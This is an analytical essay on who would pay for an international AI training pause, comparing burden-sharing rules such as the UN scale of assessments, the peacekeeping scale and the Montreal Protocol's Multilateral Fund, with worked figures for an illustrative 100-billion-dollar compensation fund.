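# Who would pay for an international AI pause: rules for financing compensation

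## What a pause fund would pay for and five ways to divide the bill

An international AI pause is an agreement among states to stop training AI systems above a stated limit, for a fixed or an open period. No such agreement exists. The proposals for one come mostly from researchers who fear that frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the training that produces them) could end in catastrophe for people everywhere. A pause would cost some states far more than others. One remedy is a compensation fund, a shared pool of money that pays states for the losses the pause causes them. The formula that sets each payer's share of the fund is a burden-sharing rule. Governments have used such formulas for decades to fund the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals and to compensate the victims of oil spills.

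Heads of government took up the question of slowing AI development in September 2026. That month Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation among states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China, with the next round due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few days later Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

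None of this is a pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. Their proposed path to adoption reaches the treaty only at the fourth stage, two stages after secure channels between American and Chinese officials.

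### What would stop, and who would lose by it

The draft is also the best guide to what a fund would have to pay for. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it. MIRI campaigns against the building of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft sets its training limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The ban would affect developers immediately because they already train models above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

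The MIRI draft would also restrict hardware and research. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips would become illegal or subject to review. These research restrictions greatly affect the size of the losses. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on when such limits should end, points out that a cap on computing power alone would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms would continue to drive it. Developers under a bare cap would therefore lose less than under the MIRI draft and have a smaller claim on any fund.

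In either case, companies could keep running and selling the models they already have, and the draft leaves room for narrow systems in medicine or self-driving cars. So the loss is only the difference between what the industry would have earned with new models and what it would earn with old ones. The first figure has to be forecast, because it depends on systems that nobody has built.

Developers would clearly lose, because they have bought chips and hired researchers to build models they could no longer train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and expect some experts to be out of work. Chip makers would lose too. The treaty's governing council could limit how many AI chips they produce in a year, and the ban on better designs would remove customers' main reason to replace chips that still work. These losses would fall on very few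 places. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

Data-centre hosts would have to admit inspectors and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not determine. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into someone else's building.

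States that count on AI for growth would also lose expected revenue. Finke assumes that the signatories of a pause would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. A government that believes this would give up revenue it has never had but may already have begun to plan on. The United States would also give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a cost, along with the losses to industry and financial markets.

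### Why a treaty might compensate anyone

There is a respectable argument against paying states to pause. If superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, a state that stops building it makes no sacrifice and needs no compensation. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, describes the race as a coordination problem in which nobody benefits from building machines that go rogue, but AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. On that view, a promise that binds all the rivals is enough without payments.

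Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on a 10 percent chance of extinction, which they think should move any government, but governments do not share that estimate. They admit that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that puts the risk at one in a thousand and expects large gains from AI will see a pause as a bad bargain, and the more AI it has, the worse the bargain will look. Compensation can make a pause worthwhile for such a government even if arguments about the danger have not persuaded it.

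A pause also needs nearly every country to take part. The same paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, the next contender would catch up in a couple of years. Every state able to undermine the pause can therefore ask for compensation in return for joining.

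Compensation affects whether states stay in a pause as much as whether they join. In the scenario that Finke considers, no signatory can switch off another's chips, and the great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. A yearly payment that ends on the day a state resumes training would give them a material reason too, but it could also give them a reason to prolong the pause for too long. Finke warns that some actors may spend resources on keeping the limits in place after safe development has become possible, and a government that receives several billion dollars a year from a fund would have reason to be one of them. The promise of compensation could also reward whoever has built the most by the time negotiators set the baseline, so talk of a fund might speed up the construction that the treaty is meant to restrain. Setting the baseline at a past date would remove most of that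 temptation.

The MIRI draft relies on other inducements. Only states that join could run large clusters or count on buying AI chips, and those that stay out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. This is a strong offer to a country that imports its chips but a weak one to the United States, which has the most to give up and whose companies design most AI chips.

### How much, to whom and from whom

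A compensation fund raises three questions: how much the pause costs each state, who may draw on the fund, and who pays into it. Eligibility is hard to settle even on its own. Taiwan, for instance, would be among the heaviest losers but is not a member of the United Nations. Scher and colleagues propose that it adhere to the agreement through a side arrangement, as it does with nuclear safeguards. A burden-sharing rule settles only who pays. We can study that question separately because a treaty that awards a state 10 billion dollars could raise the money in many ways without changing the award.

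A state's net position is what it receives from the fund minus what it pays in. A state that receives 10 billion dollars and contributes 25 billion is a net payer of 15 billion, whatever the treaty calls the transfers. Net position matters most for the leading AI power, which would have both the largest claim to compensation and the greatest ability to pay.

Five burden-sharing rules have working precedents and could plausibly serve a pause:

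1. Under the UN scale of assessments, each state pays the percentage that it pays towards the regular UN budget, a figure that starts from national income and includes relief for poorer members.
2. Under a national-income rule, each state pays in plain proportion to the size of its economy, without the UN's adjustments.
3. Under a compute-share rule, each state pays in proportion to its part of the world's AI computing capacity, whether one measures that by where the chips stand, who owns them or who uses them.
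4. Under a beneficiaries-pay rule, each state pays in proportion to what it gains from the pause, which here means mainly safety.
5. Under a developer levy, AI companies or chip owners pay a charge directly, and treasuries pay nothing.

The UN scale and the national-income rule are both based on capacity to pay, so richer states contribute more. A compute-share rule instead bases contributions on who holds the computing power that the pause restricts. The developer levy changes which states or companies owe anything at all, which can matter more than any adjustment to the percentages.

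To show what the rules would do, we apply them all to one fund, which we assume needs 100 billion dollars a year. We chose that figure because it makes one percent equal to one billion dollars. Real losses could be far smaller or far larger.

### What existing proposals say about money

Plans for a world AI body tend to leave funding out, as Curl (2024) complained in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, an article in the legal and security magazine Lawfare. He used the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI body would cost per year, depending on its task. A panel that builds scientific consensus would cost 5 to 50 million dollars. A body that enforces standards, the closest on his list to an agency that polices a pause, would cost 50 to 500 million. Joint research and sharing AI's benefits would be the most expensive tasks, at 1 to 10 billion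 each. An organisation that did all six tasks on his list, each at the top of its range, would need about 22 billion dollars a year. The illustrative fund is more than four times that, and at least 200 times the budget of an enforcement agency. Curl also mentions proposals that exceed 100 billion dollars, but that figure is the total budget for an AI organisation and is unrelated to compensation.

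Both treaty texts connected with MIRI address running costs. The later one, by Scher and colleagues, has no clause compensating states for their losses. In their notes, compensation is always something a government pays its own people. The American government could take over chips under the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair payment for property seized for public use. Other governments might buy chips outright, or offer owners cheap electricity if they move their machines into monitored buildings. Each state would thus bear its own losses, which is a kind of burden-sharing rule, and the harshest one possible for the country with the most chips. The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its articles on training, chips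 and research impose much the same restrictions and also offer states no payment for accepting them.

The United Nations' discussions of AI funding have been about helping countries that lack AI capacity. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, follows up an advisory body's idea of a global fund that would "put a floor under the AI divide". It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and hardly any experts to those that train their own foundation models. The need is greatest in the bottom tier, while countries in the top tier, according to the report, may not need basic support at all. Under a pause fund, by contrast, the countries that train foundation models would have the large claims, and a country with no AI industry would have next to none, though it might still owe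 a contribution. Voluntary giving is a doubtful basis for such a transfer, because donors may well help a poor country buy computers out of goodwill, but few would make a gift to the richest country in the world.

Curl distrusts voluntary money for a different reason. More than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and some observers believed that it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's. He therefore wants an AI body to be able to do its core work even if every donor stopped giving, which would require assessed contributions, payments that members owe under a formula. He would allow some leniency, as when CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during the debt crisis of 2011. He would also allow penalties, such as the loss of voting rights that the UN imposed on Lebanon in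 2023. The case for assessed contributions is even stronger for a compensation fund, because paying out is all that the fund does. If a large contributor falls behind, some state goes without its compensation and has an excuse to start training again.

Curl argues that each member's contribution should depend on how much it benefits from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade. For a joint AI research body, he suggests counting researchers or papers. He gives the example of CERN, where Italians make up 16.1 percent of the personnel and Germans 9.3 percent, so charging by staff numbers would make Italy pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. He adds that such a scheme would need merit-based hiring and a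 cap on contributions, since members would otherwise manipulate the count.

A state with many ships gains a great deal from orderly shipping, so tonnage reflects both the size of its fleet and the size of its benefit. The closest equivalent in AI is computing capacity. But the state with the most chips loses the most from a pause, and the safety it gets in return is not obviously greater than any other state's. If contributions are to follow the benefit, they should follow safety, which might mean basing them on population or wealth at risk rather than chips. Compute share and beneficiaries-pay therefore have to be separate rules for a pause fund, while in shipping tonnage serves for both.

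Curl also suggests that an AI body raise part of its own budget through fees. If member states required the 45 or so companies able to build foundation models to undergo an audit at about 200,000 dollars each, the fees would bring in roughly 10 million dollars a year, which would help fund an inspectorate. Raising 100 billion dollars from the same companies would require an average of 2.2 billion dollars each, which would be a tax rather than a fee for a service.

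Both treaty drafts contain funding clauses, but the clauses differ sharply. Under Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the parties would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, and all of them would fund it through assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's. A 15-member Executive Council would set the minimum and maximum share that any one party could owe. Parties could also give voluntarily to safety research and to training and equipping national bodies.

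Scher and colleagues replaced this with a much narrower rule. Only members of the Executive Council pay, on a scale the council sets, and its first members are the United States and China. The change follows from their view that power over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, and MIRI expects that the membership may "perhaps ultimately" remain those two. The arrangement is sensible enough for a modest inspectorate, since two governments that insist on running it can afford to pay for it. It would be an odd way to finance compensation. Germany and Japan would enjoy the safety of the pause and owe nothing unless they joined the council, and the two main payers would also be two of the main claimants. The rule also has no formula for dividing the 100 billion. The council acts by consensus, so either government could refuse a scale it disliked, and the split would be whatever the United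 States and China agreed on.

The book's treaty has a different weak point, the ceiling. For an agency that costs 500 million dollars a year, moving the ceiling by one percentage point shifts 5 million dollars, too little to worry a finance minister. For the illustrative fund, the same change would shift a billion dollars every year. Under the treaty, the Executive Council would set the ceiling by majority vote, with one vote per member, so the state with the largest bill could be outvoted on how large that bill may be.

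## The UN scale of assessments

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would derive its contributions from the UN scale. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, sets each member's percentage share of UN expenses for three years at a time. Its latest resolution on the scale, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027 and reaffirms that members should pay "broadly according to capacity to pay". An 18-member Committee on Contributions prepares the figures, and the *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) explains how.

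### From income to a percentage

The calculation starts from gross national income (GNI), the total a country's residents earn in a year at home and abroad. Statisticians convert it to dollars at market exchange rates, unless those rates would badly distort the result. In 2024 the committee used inflation-adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela instead. It then calculated the scale twice, using average incomes for 2020–2022 and for 2017–2022, and took the mean of the two results. The double calculation is a compromise from 2000 between those who wanted a short base period and those who wanted a long one. A long period smooths out recessions and wars, but it also holds down the bill of a fast-growing economy. According to the UN's statisticians, the base period affects the outcome more than any other element of the method.

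The next step, debt relief, deducts 12.5 percent of a country's foreign debt from each year's income, on the assumption that countries repay their debt over eight years. Only countries below the World Bank's high-income line qualify. The deduction shifts less than one percentage point of the scale between countries.

The discount for low income per head moves about ten times as much. The threshold is the world's average income per head, which was $11,897 in the three-year calculation and $11,473 in the six-year one. A country below it gets a discount on its counted income:

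discount = 80% × (1 − income per head ÷ threshold)

A state whose average income per person is half the threshold is 50 percent below it. The formula cuts that state's counted income by 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. If the state had 1 percent of the world's income, its counted share falls to 0.6 percent. India is much further below the threshold, so the formula cuts its counted income by about two-thirds.

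Three limits complete the formula. No member pays less than 0.001 percent, which came to $31,509 in 2024. This floor raised the bills of 14 very small economies in the latest calculation. The least developed countries, a UN category that then had 45 members, each pay at most 0.01 percent. Without this limit, Bangladesh would owe about 17 times as much. No member pays more than 22 percent, a ceiling that affects only the United States.

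| Percent of total | Share of world income | After debt relief | After low-income discount | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.930 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.106 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.010 |

### Who absorbs the discounts

The percentages have to add up to 100, so other states must cover every discount. The states above the income threshold do so in proportion to their incomes, except for the United States. The committee's reason is that if the United States took on part of the cost and then hit its ceiling, the formula would spread the excess over all the other members, including the poor ones that had just received the discount. The other rich states therefore pay more. Japan's and Germany's assessments are each about 26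 percent higher than their shares of world income.

Without the ceiling, the United States would pay 25.283 percent, not counting its part of the cost of the low-income discounts. Including that part would raise its share to about 28 percent, by a rough calculation from the committee's figures. The ceiling therefore lowers the US share by 3.3 percentage points on the first estimate and about 6 on the second.

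Governments set the ceiling by bargaining, and they have lowered it from 39.89 percent in 1946 to 25 percent in 1974 and 22 percent in 2001. Before the last cut, the United States, the largest contributor, had withheld dues, owed the UN a great deal of money and was in danger of losing its vote. Congress made payment conditional on reforms under a law known as the Helms-Biden agreement, and a lower American share was one of the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

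Americans still disagree about whether the US share is fair. *United Nations Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that some complain that the United States provides the bulk of the money but has minimal influence over the budget, while others reply that the assessment roughly matches the country's share of world income. Current figures support the second view, since the United States has about 25 percent of world income and pays 22 percent of the budget.

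China has seen the largest recent change. Its share rose by 4.75 points, from 15.254 percent in 2022–2024 to 20.004 percent, although its share of world income grew by only 1.8 points. Much of the remaining increase came from the income threshold below which countries receive a discount. China's income per head rose above the world average in the three-year calculation, so China lost its discount there and began paying for other countries' discounts. It was still below the average in the six-year calculation. Averaged over both, China's income per head was $11,683 and the world's was $11,685. For a fund of $100 billion a year, the increase would have added $4.75 billion a year to China's bill without any renegotiation of the treaty.

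### The peacekeeping scale

Peacekeeping missions have a separate budget and a different scale, which adjusts the regular one for each group of countries. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) gives the rates. Most rich countries pay their regular percentage. A few small wealthy states, among them Singapore and Qatar, get a 7.5 percent discount. Brazil, India and most other developing countries get 80 percent, and the least developed countries get 90 percent.

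The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) cover the cost of all these discounts in proportion to their regular shares. Each pays a surcharge of about 19 percent of its regular rate, and the 22 percent ceiling does not limit the total. In 2025 the surcharge raised the American rate from 22 to 26.16 percent and the Chinese rate from 20 to 23.79 percent.

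The usual justification for charging the permanent members of the Security Council extra is that they have a special responsibility for peace and security. They can also veto any mission, and so prevent the expense.

The peacekeeping scale is the closest thing in the UN system to a precedent for charging the leading AI powers more than their wealth alone would justify. A pause treaty could put the United States and China in the top group because their companies build the most capable models, and leave Britain, France and Russia at their regular rates. If the United States and China alone covered all the discounts, they would pay 27.1 percent and 24.7 percent respectively.

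The analogy is limited because the list of leading AI powers could change within a few years, while the Security Council's permanent seats belong to the same five states as in 1945. A state close to joining the list would have a reason to understate its progress. The permanent members also received a great deal of power along with their surcharge. The United States and China would presumably want comparable control over a pause fund, and the other payers would have to decide whether the extra contribution was worth giving them that control.

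### Both scales applied to 100 billion dollars

The table shows what some UN members would owe the illustrative fund each year, in billions of dollars, under the regular scale and the 2025 peacekeeping rates.

| Payer | Regular scale | Peacekeeping scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00 | 26.16 |
| China | 20.00 | 23.79 |
| Japan | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Germany | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| United Kingdom | 3.99 | 4.75 |
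| France | 3.86 | 4.59 |
| South Korea | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Russia | 2.09 | 2.49 |
| Brazil | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| Netherlands | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| India | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| The other 182 members | 29.27 | 21.46 |

The United States and China would provide 42 percent of the money on the regular scale and half of it on the peacekeeping scale. Switching to the peacekeeping scale would matter most to large developing countries. India would save almost 900 million dollars a year and Brazil more than 1.1 billion, which might well decide whether they joined. A country paying the minimum rate, such as Tuvalu, would owe a million dollars on the regular scale and 100,000 on the peacekeeping scale.

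These sums have no precedent in the UN's own finances. The illustrative fund is 29 times the size of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which is 3.45 billion dollars. The United States would pay 22 billion dollars into the fund, compared with about 760 million toward the regular budget. Finance ministries have accepted the UN formula only for bills about the size of those for the regular budget.

### A ready formula that ignores AI

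Using the UN's existing formula would save negotiators a lot of work. The General Assembly has used the same basic method for every scale since 2001, and some other international organisations follow the UN's scale. The UN already collects income and population figures for every member, and estimates them when a government reports late. It also has a procedure for appeals. In 2024 Iran, Lebanon and Libya asked for different exchange rates, and the Committee on Contributions turned Libya down. Negotiators who wrote their own formula would have to settle these questions again, knowing how much each answer would cost their own countries.

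The scale also covers nearly every state in the world. This makes it convenient for financing a pause, and also fair, because people in every country would share in the safety that a pause is supposed to bring. The main gap is Taiwan, which is not a UN member and so would owe nothing. The UN charges the Holy See and Palestine, which are also non-members, half of a notional rate based on each one's income. Taiwan's rate would be easy to calculate the same way, but China would probably object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state.

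A more serious problem is that the scale does not measure a country's involvement in AI. Brazil would pay more than the Netherlands on the regular scale, although the Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML. Italy would owe 2.8 billion dollars a year, mostly to compensate for losses in countries whose AI industries are far bigger than its own. A country that allowed huge data centres on its territory would owe no more than a country with the same income that had none.

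This is defensible, because rich countries often pay for public goods even when they did little to create the need for them, and a formula that ignores AI gives nobody a reason to hide chips. But the case is strongest when the money goes to poor countries or to a common service. Here much of it would go to the United States, and Italy's treasury would have to explain to Italian voters why they were compensating a richer country for profits its companies had not yet made.

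The scale also relies on old figures. The 2025–2027 scale uses incomes up to 2022, so it leaves out most of the money that AI companies have earned. Because of the same delay, if a pause reduced American growth, the American share of the fund would not fall until several years later.

The ceiling saves the United States about 113 million dollars a year on the regular budget, by the narrower estimate of its effect. On the illustrative fund it would save the United States 3.28 billion dollars, which other countries would have to make up, including an extra 630 million from China and about 316 million from Japan. The United States would probably also have the largest claim on the fund, so the other payers would be giving it both a discount on its contribution and compensation.

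Lowering the ceiling would make this worse, but it would also make the fund less dependent on any single member. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, proposed cutting the UN's ceiling from 25 percent to 10 percent for that reason in 1985. With a 10 percent ceiling on the present scale, the United States and China would each pay 10 billion dollars towards the illustrative fund, and the other members would have to pay 80 billion instead of 58 billion. Japan's bill would rise to about 9.6 billion and Germany's to about 7.9 billion. No government could remove more than a tenth of the fund's income by refusing to pay.

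### Unpaid bills

Palme's worry about dependence on one member has proved well founded. On 30 September 2026 the United States owed the UN 4.26 billion dollars, of which 1.31 billion was for the regular budget and 2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) gives these figures, the latest from the Congressional Research Service. The debt equals about two years of American dues. If the illustrative fund used the regular scale and the United States paid it as it has paid the UN, the fund would be short by around 44 billion dollars.

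China has also paid late, though it has owed less than the United States. At the end of April it owed 429 million dollars to the regular budget and 870 million for peacekeeping, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), a summary of a briefing by the UN's top management official. On 1 September it paid 641 million towards the regular budget. By the end of that month all members other than the United States together owed only about 150 million to that budget, based on subtracting the American debt from the total in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). India's delegate told the UN in October that two unnamed members accounted for about 88 percent of the 4.1 billion dollars outstanding for peacekeeping. If they were the United States and China, as in April, China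 still owed about 650 million.

Part of the American debt exists because Congress capped the country's peacekeeping payments at 25 percent of the total in 1994. The UN charges more than that, so the unpaid difference accumulates every year even when the United States pays all that the law allows. If Congress applied the same cap to a pause fund that used the peacekeeping scale, the United States would fall about 1.2 billion dollars further behind each year. A treaty that set the American share above 25 percent would therefore need Congress to agree to that percentage in advance.

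Most of the recent shortfall results from deliberate US policy. The Trump administration has delayed or halted payments to the regular budget and to peacekeeping, and it is withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, including more than 30 UN bodies. The United States, the largest payer, has also attached conditions to payment, although the General Assembly's resolution urges members to pay "without imposing conditions". The Congressional Research Service cites reports that in April 2026 the administration offered to pay a significant part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and cut senior posts.

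Something similar could happen to a pause fund, with larger sums at stake. An American administration that disliked the inspectors' methods, or thought China was cheating, could hold back its 22 billion until it was satisfied. The UN can cut spending when it faces a shortfall, and in 2026 it reduced its regular budget by 15 percent and its staff by 19 percent. A compensation fund would have hardly any staff or operating costs to cut.

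An accounting rule has made the UN's shortage of money worse. When the UN spends less than its budget, it has to credit the difference to members against their future bills, even if it spent less only because some of them had not paid. The UN expected to give back about 1.3 billion dollars in 2027 that it had never collected. The General Assembly revised the financial rules in June 2026 to ease the shortage for a time. A pause fund could avoid this problem by returning a surplus only when it had actually received the money.

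The penalty for not paying is weak by comparison. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years of contributions, although the Assembly can make exceptions for countries that cannot pay. The rule seems to have some effect on the United States. UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*, citing Reuters, reports that the country paid 725 million dollars to the regular budget and 102 million for peacekeeping in September 2026, and that a UN spokesman said it was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027. But the payment was just large enough to remove that risk, and most of the debt remained. The countries that lose their votes tend to be poor or in turmoil. In June 2024 they were Afghanistan and Venezuela, while Somalia, which had received exemptions for more than 20 years, kept its vote.

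The United States could withhold about 44 billion dollars from the illustrative fund before a rule like Article 19 took effect. The penalty would have to apply much sooner, perhaps after a few months, and be more severe than the loss of a vote. The fund could refuse to compensate a state in arrears, which would put pressure on a government with a large claim but not on one that only pays into the fund.

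Assessed contributions work for most governments most of the time. By the end of September 2026, 141 members had paid their regular dues for the year in full. But one or two governments owe nearly all of the unpaid money, and a pause fund that used the same scale of assessments would rely just as heavily on them.

### The next scale

The current percentages expire at the end of 2027. The UN General Assembly has asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method and report during its session that autumn. The committee has been divided on the main questions for years, and in 2024 it could do little more than record the disagreements.

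Members disagree most about the low-income discount. Some argue that it no longer serves its purpose, since 106 of the 133 countries that receive it are middle-income and almost a third of the relief goes to the upper-middle-income group. The World Bank counts a country as low-income only if its income per head is below about $1,050. If the UN used that threshold, the discount would almost disappear, and the bills of India and Indonesia would rise steeply. Other members defend the present threshold because it follows the world average and because countries do lose the discount as their incomes rise, as China is doing.

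A second proposal would limit how far any state's share could rise above its share of world income. The suggested margins are 20 or 30 percent, and Japan and Germany would gain from the 20 percent margin. Opponents said this would cancel part of the relief for poorer countries and asked instead for a cap that protected the developing countries and China. There is also pressure to simplify the whole system. In Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget is also the Biggest* (2025), Mandeep Tiwana, head of the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, called for dues set at a small percentage of national income.

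The committee has not settled any of this. At its June 2025 session, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* web page, it reaffirmed national income as the basis of the scale and asked governments for better data on disposable income, which would also count money that migrants send home. Every review since 2001 has kept the current method, and this one may well do the same. China's share could still rise again under that method if its income per head also passes the world average in the six-year calculation.

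The drafters of a pause treaty would therefore have to choose between two ways of using the scale. They could write the 2025–2027 percentages into the treaty, which would fix each government's share, but those shares would gradually stop matching what each country can afford. Or they could refer to whatever scale the General Assembly has most recently adopted. A vote about the UN's own budget would then also shift billions of dollars between members of the pause, and governments would bargain over the UN scale with the pause fund in mind.

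## The Montreal Protocol fund and its closed list of payers

The United Nations charges every member a share of its budget, even if the amount is small. The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol bases contributions on the UN's percentages but collects from only 49 states, and the countries that receive its money pay nothing.

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in old refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had used little of these chemicals and objected to paying for the substitutes. In 1990 the developed countries promised to finance a fund to cover their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching that the fund's governing committee accepts. The fund began work in 1991 with a three-year budget of $160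 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both did.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the closest precedent for a pause fund, since it pays countries to give up a technology for everyone's safety. Its costs are easier to measure, though, because an engineer can work out the price of converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant, whereas governments would have to forecast the losses from a pause. An Executive Committee, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries, judges the claims project by project. In July 2026 it approved 111.3 million dollars for work in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Much of the current work concerns hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.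 The treaty's member states added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

### How the parties agree on a total

The parties refill the fund every three years, a process called replenishment. They first ask a panel of technical and economic experts what developing countries will need, as they did for 2027–2029 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. The panel presents its first estimate to a working group in the summer, and the parties agree on the amount at their annual meeting in the autumn.

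For 2024–2026, the parties to the protocol agreed on 965 million dollars for the fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that only 525.6 million of this was new money. Another 428.7 million came from contributions due for the previous three years and other sources, and the rest was interest.

The next replenishment is smaller. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the expert panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the talks. The parties approved 695 million, with 360 million in new contributions and 335 million left over, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The total is 57 percent of the panel's low estimate and 41 percent of its high one, and many delegates complained that it fell short of what countries needed. New contributions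 will drop by almost a third. For 2021–2023, they came to about 475 million dollars, judging from Australia's bill in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex* for those years.

The experts' estimate is therefore only a starting point for bargaining. If payers into a pause fund treated a $100 billion estimate the same way, claimants would get between $41 billion and $57 billion. A country that gets less than it hoped for from the ozone fund can convert its factories more slowly, but an underpaid member of a pause might resume training.

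### From the UN scale to 49 bills

Once the parties have a total, dividing it takes only arithmetic. The UN Environment Programme, which acts as the fund's treasurer, takes the payers' percentages from the UN scale and enlarges them until they add up to 100. No payer may exceed 22 percent. The United States is already at that limit on the UN scale, so it stays there, and the other 48 payers divide the remaining 78 percent in proportion to their UN shares. On the 2025–2027 scale, those 48 have 42.78 percent between them:

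fund share = UN percentage × 78 ÷ 42.78

Japan's 6.93 percent becomes 12.64 percent. The bills for 2024–2026 used the previous UN scale, with the following results for some of the payers.

| Payer | UN scale, percent | Fund share, percent | Yearly bill, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | 22.00 | 38,544,000 |
| Japan | 8.033 | 13.61 | 23,845,117 |
| Germany | 6.111 | 10.35 | 18,139,862 |
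| United Kingdom | 4.375 | 7.41 | 12,986,728 |
| France | 4.318 | 7.32 | 12,817,530 |
| Russia | 1.866 | 3.16 | 5,539,025 |
| Tajikistan | 0.003 | 0.005 | 8,905 |

The ceiling lowers the American share far more in the Montreal Protocol fund than at the UN. If the treasurer scaled up all 49 percentages by the same factor on the current scale, the United States would pay about 34 percent. The ceiling takes 12 points off that, compared with 3.3 points on the UN's regular scale by the narrower estimate. Countries missing from the fund's list account for a third of the UN scale. The listed countries have to cover that third, but the ceiling exempts the largest payer from helping.

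### Who is on the list

Under Article 5 of the Protocol, a developing country counts as a recipient if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person in a year. It could meet this test at any time until 1999. The treaty has no rule that turns a recipient into a payer when it becomes rich.

The list of payers looks odd today. It includes Tajikistan and Ukraine but not Singapore, South Korea, Qatar, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. It also leaves out Kyrgyzstan, which is about as poor as its neighbour Tajikistan. Slovenia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania chose to become payers around the time they joined the European Union. South Korea and Singapore do not pay, but they have generally not asked the fund for money either.

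China is the case that matters most for AI. It counts as a developing party and has received more than a billion dollars from the fund, the most of any country. Few would have disputed that status in 1990, but when the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, it also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. The vote had no effect on the fund, and China is still not among the 49 payers listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026), which the parties received in June before the latest negotiations.

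Reopening the list would be hard because the parties have always worked by consensus. In July 2026 two Eastern European candidates were competing for one seat on the committee that handles breaches of the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft report of that month's meeting, a vote on the seat would have been the first in the Protocol's 40 years. A proposal to require China to pay into the fund would be much more divisive than a contest for a committee seat.

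The same dispute has arisen at the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. In July 2026 its staff proposed a contributions policy that addressed widening the group of contributors. According to the advocacy group Third World Network, board members from developing countries objected that the climate treaties oblige developed countries to provide the money. Their position is understandable, because a country that contributes voluntarily once may later be put on the list of countries required to pay.

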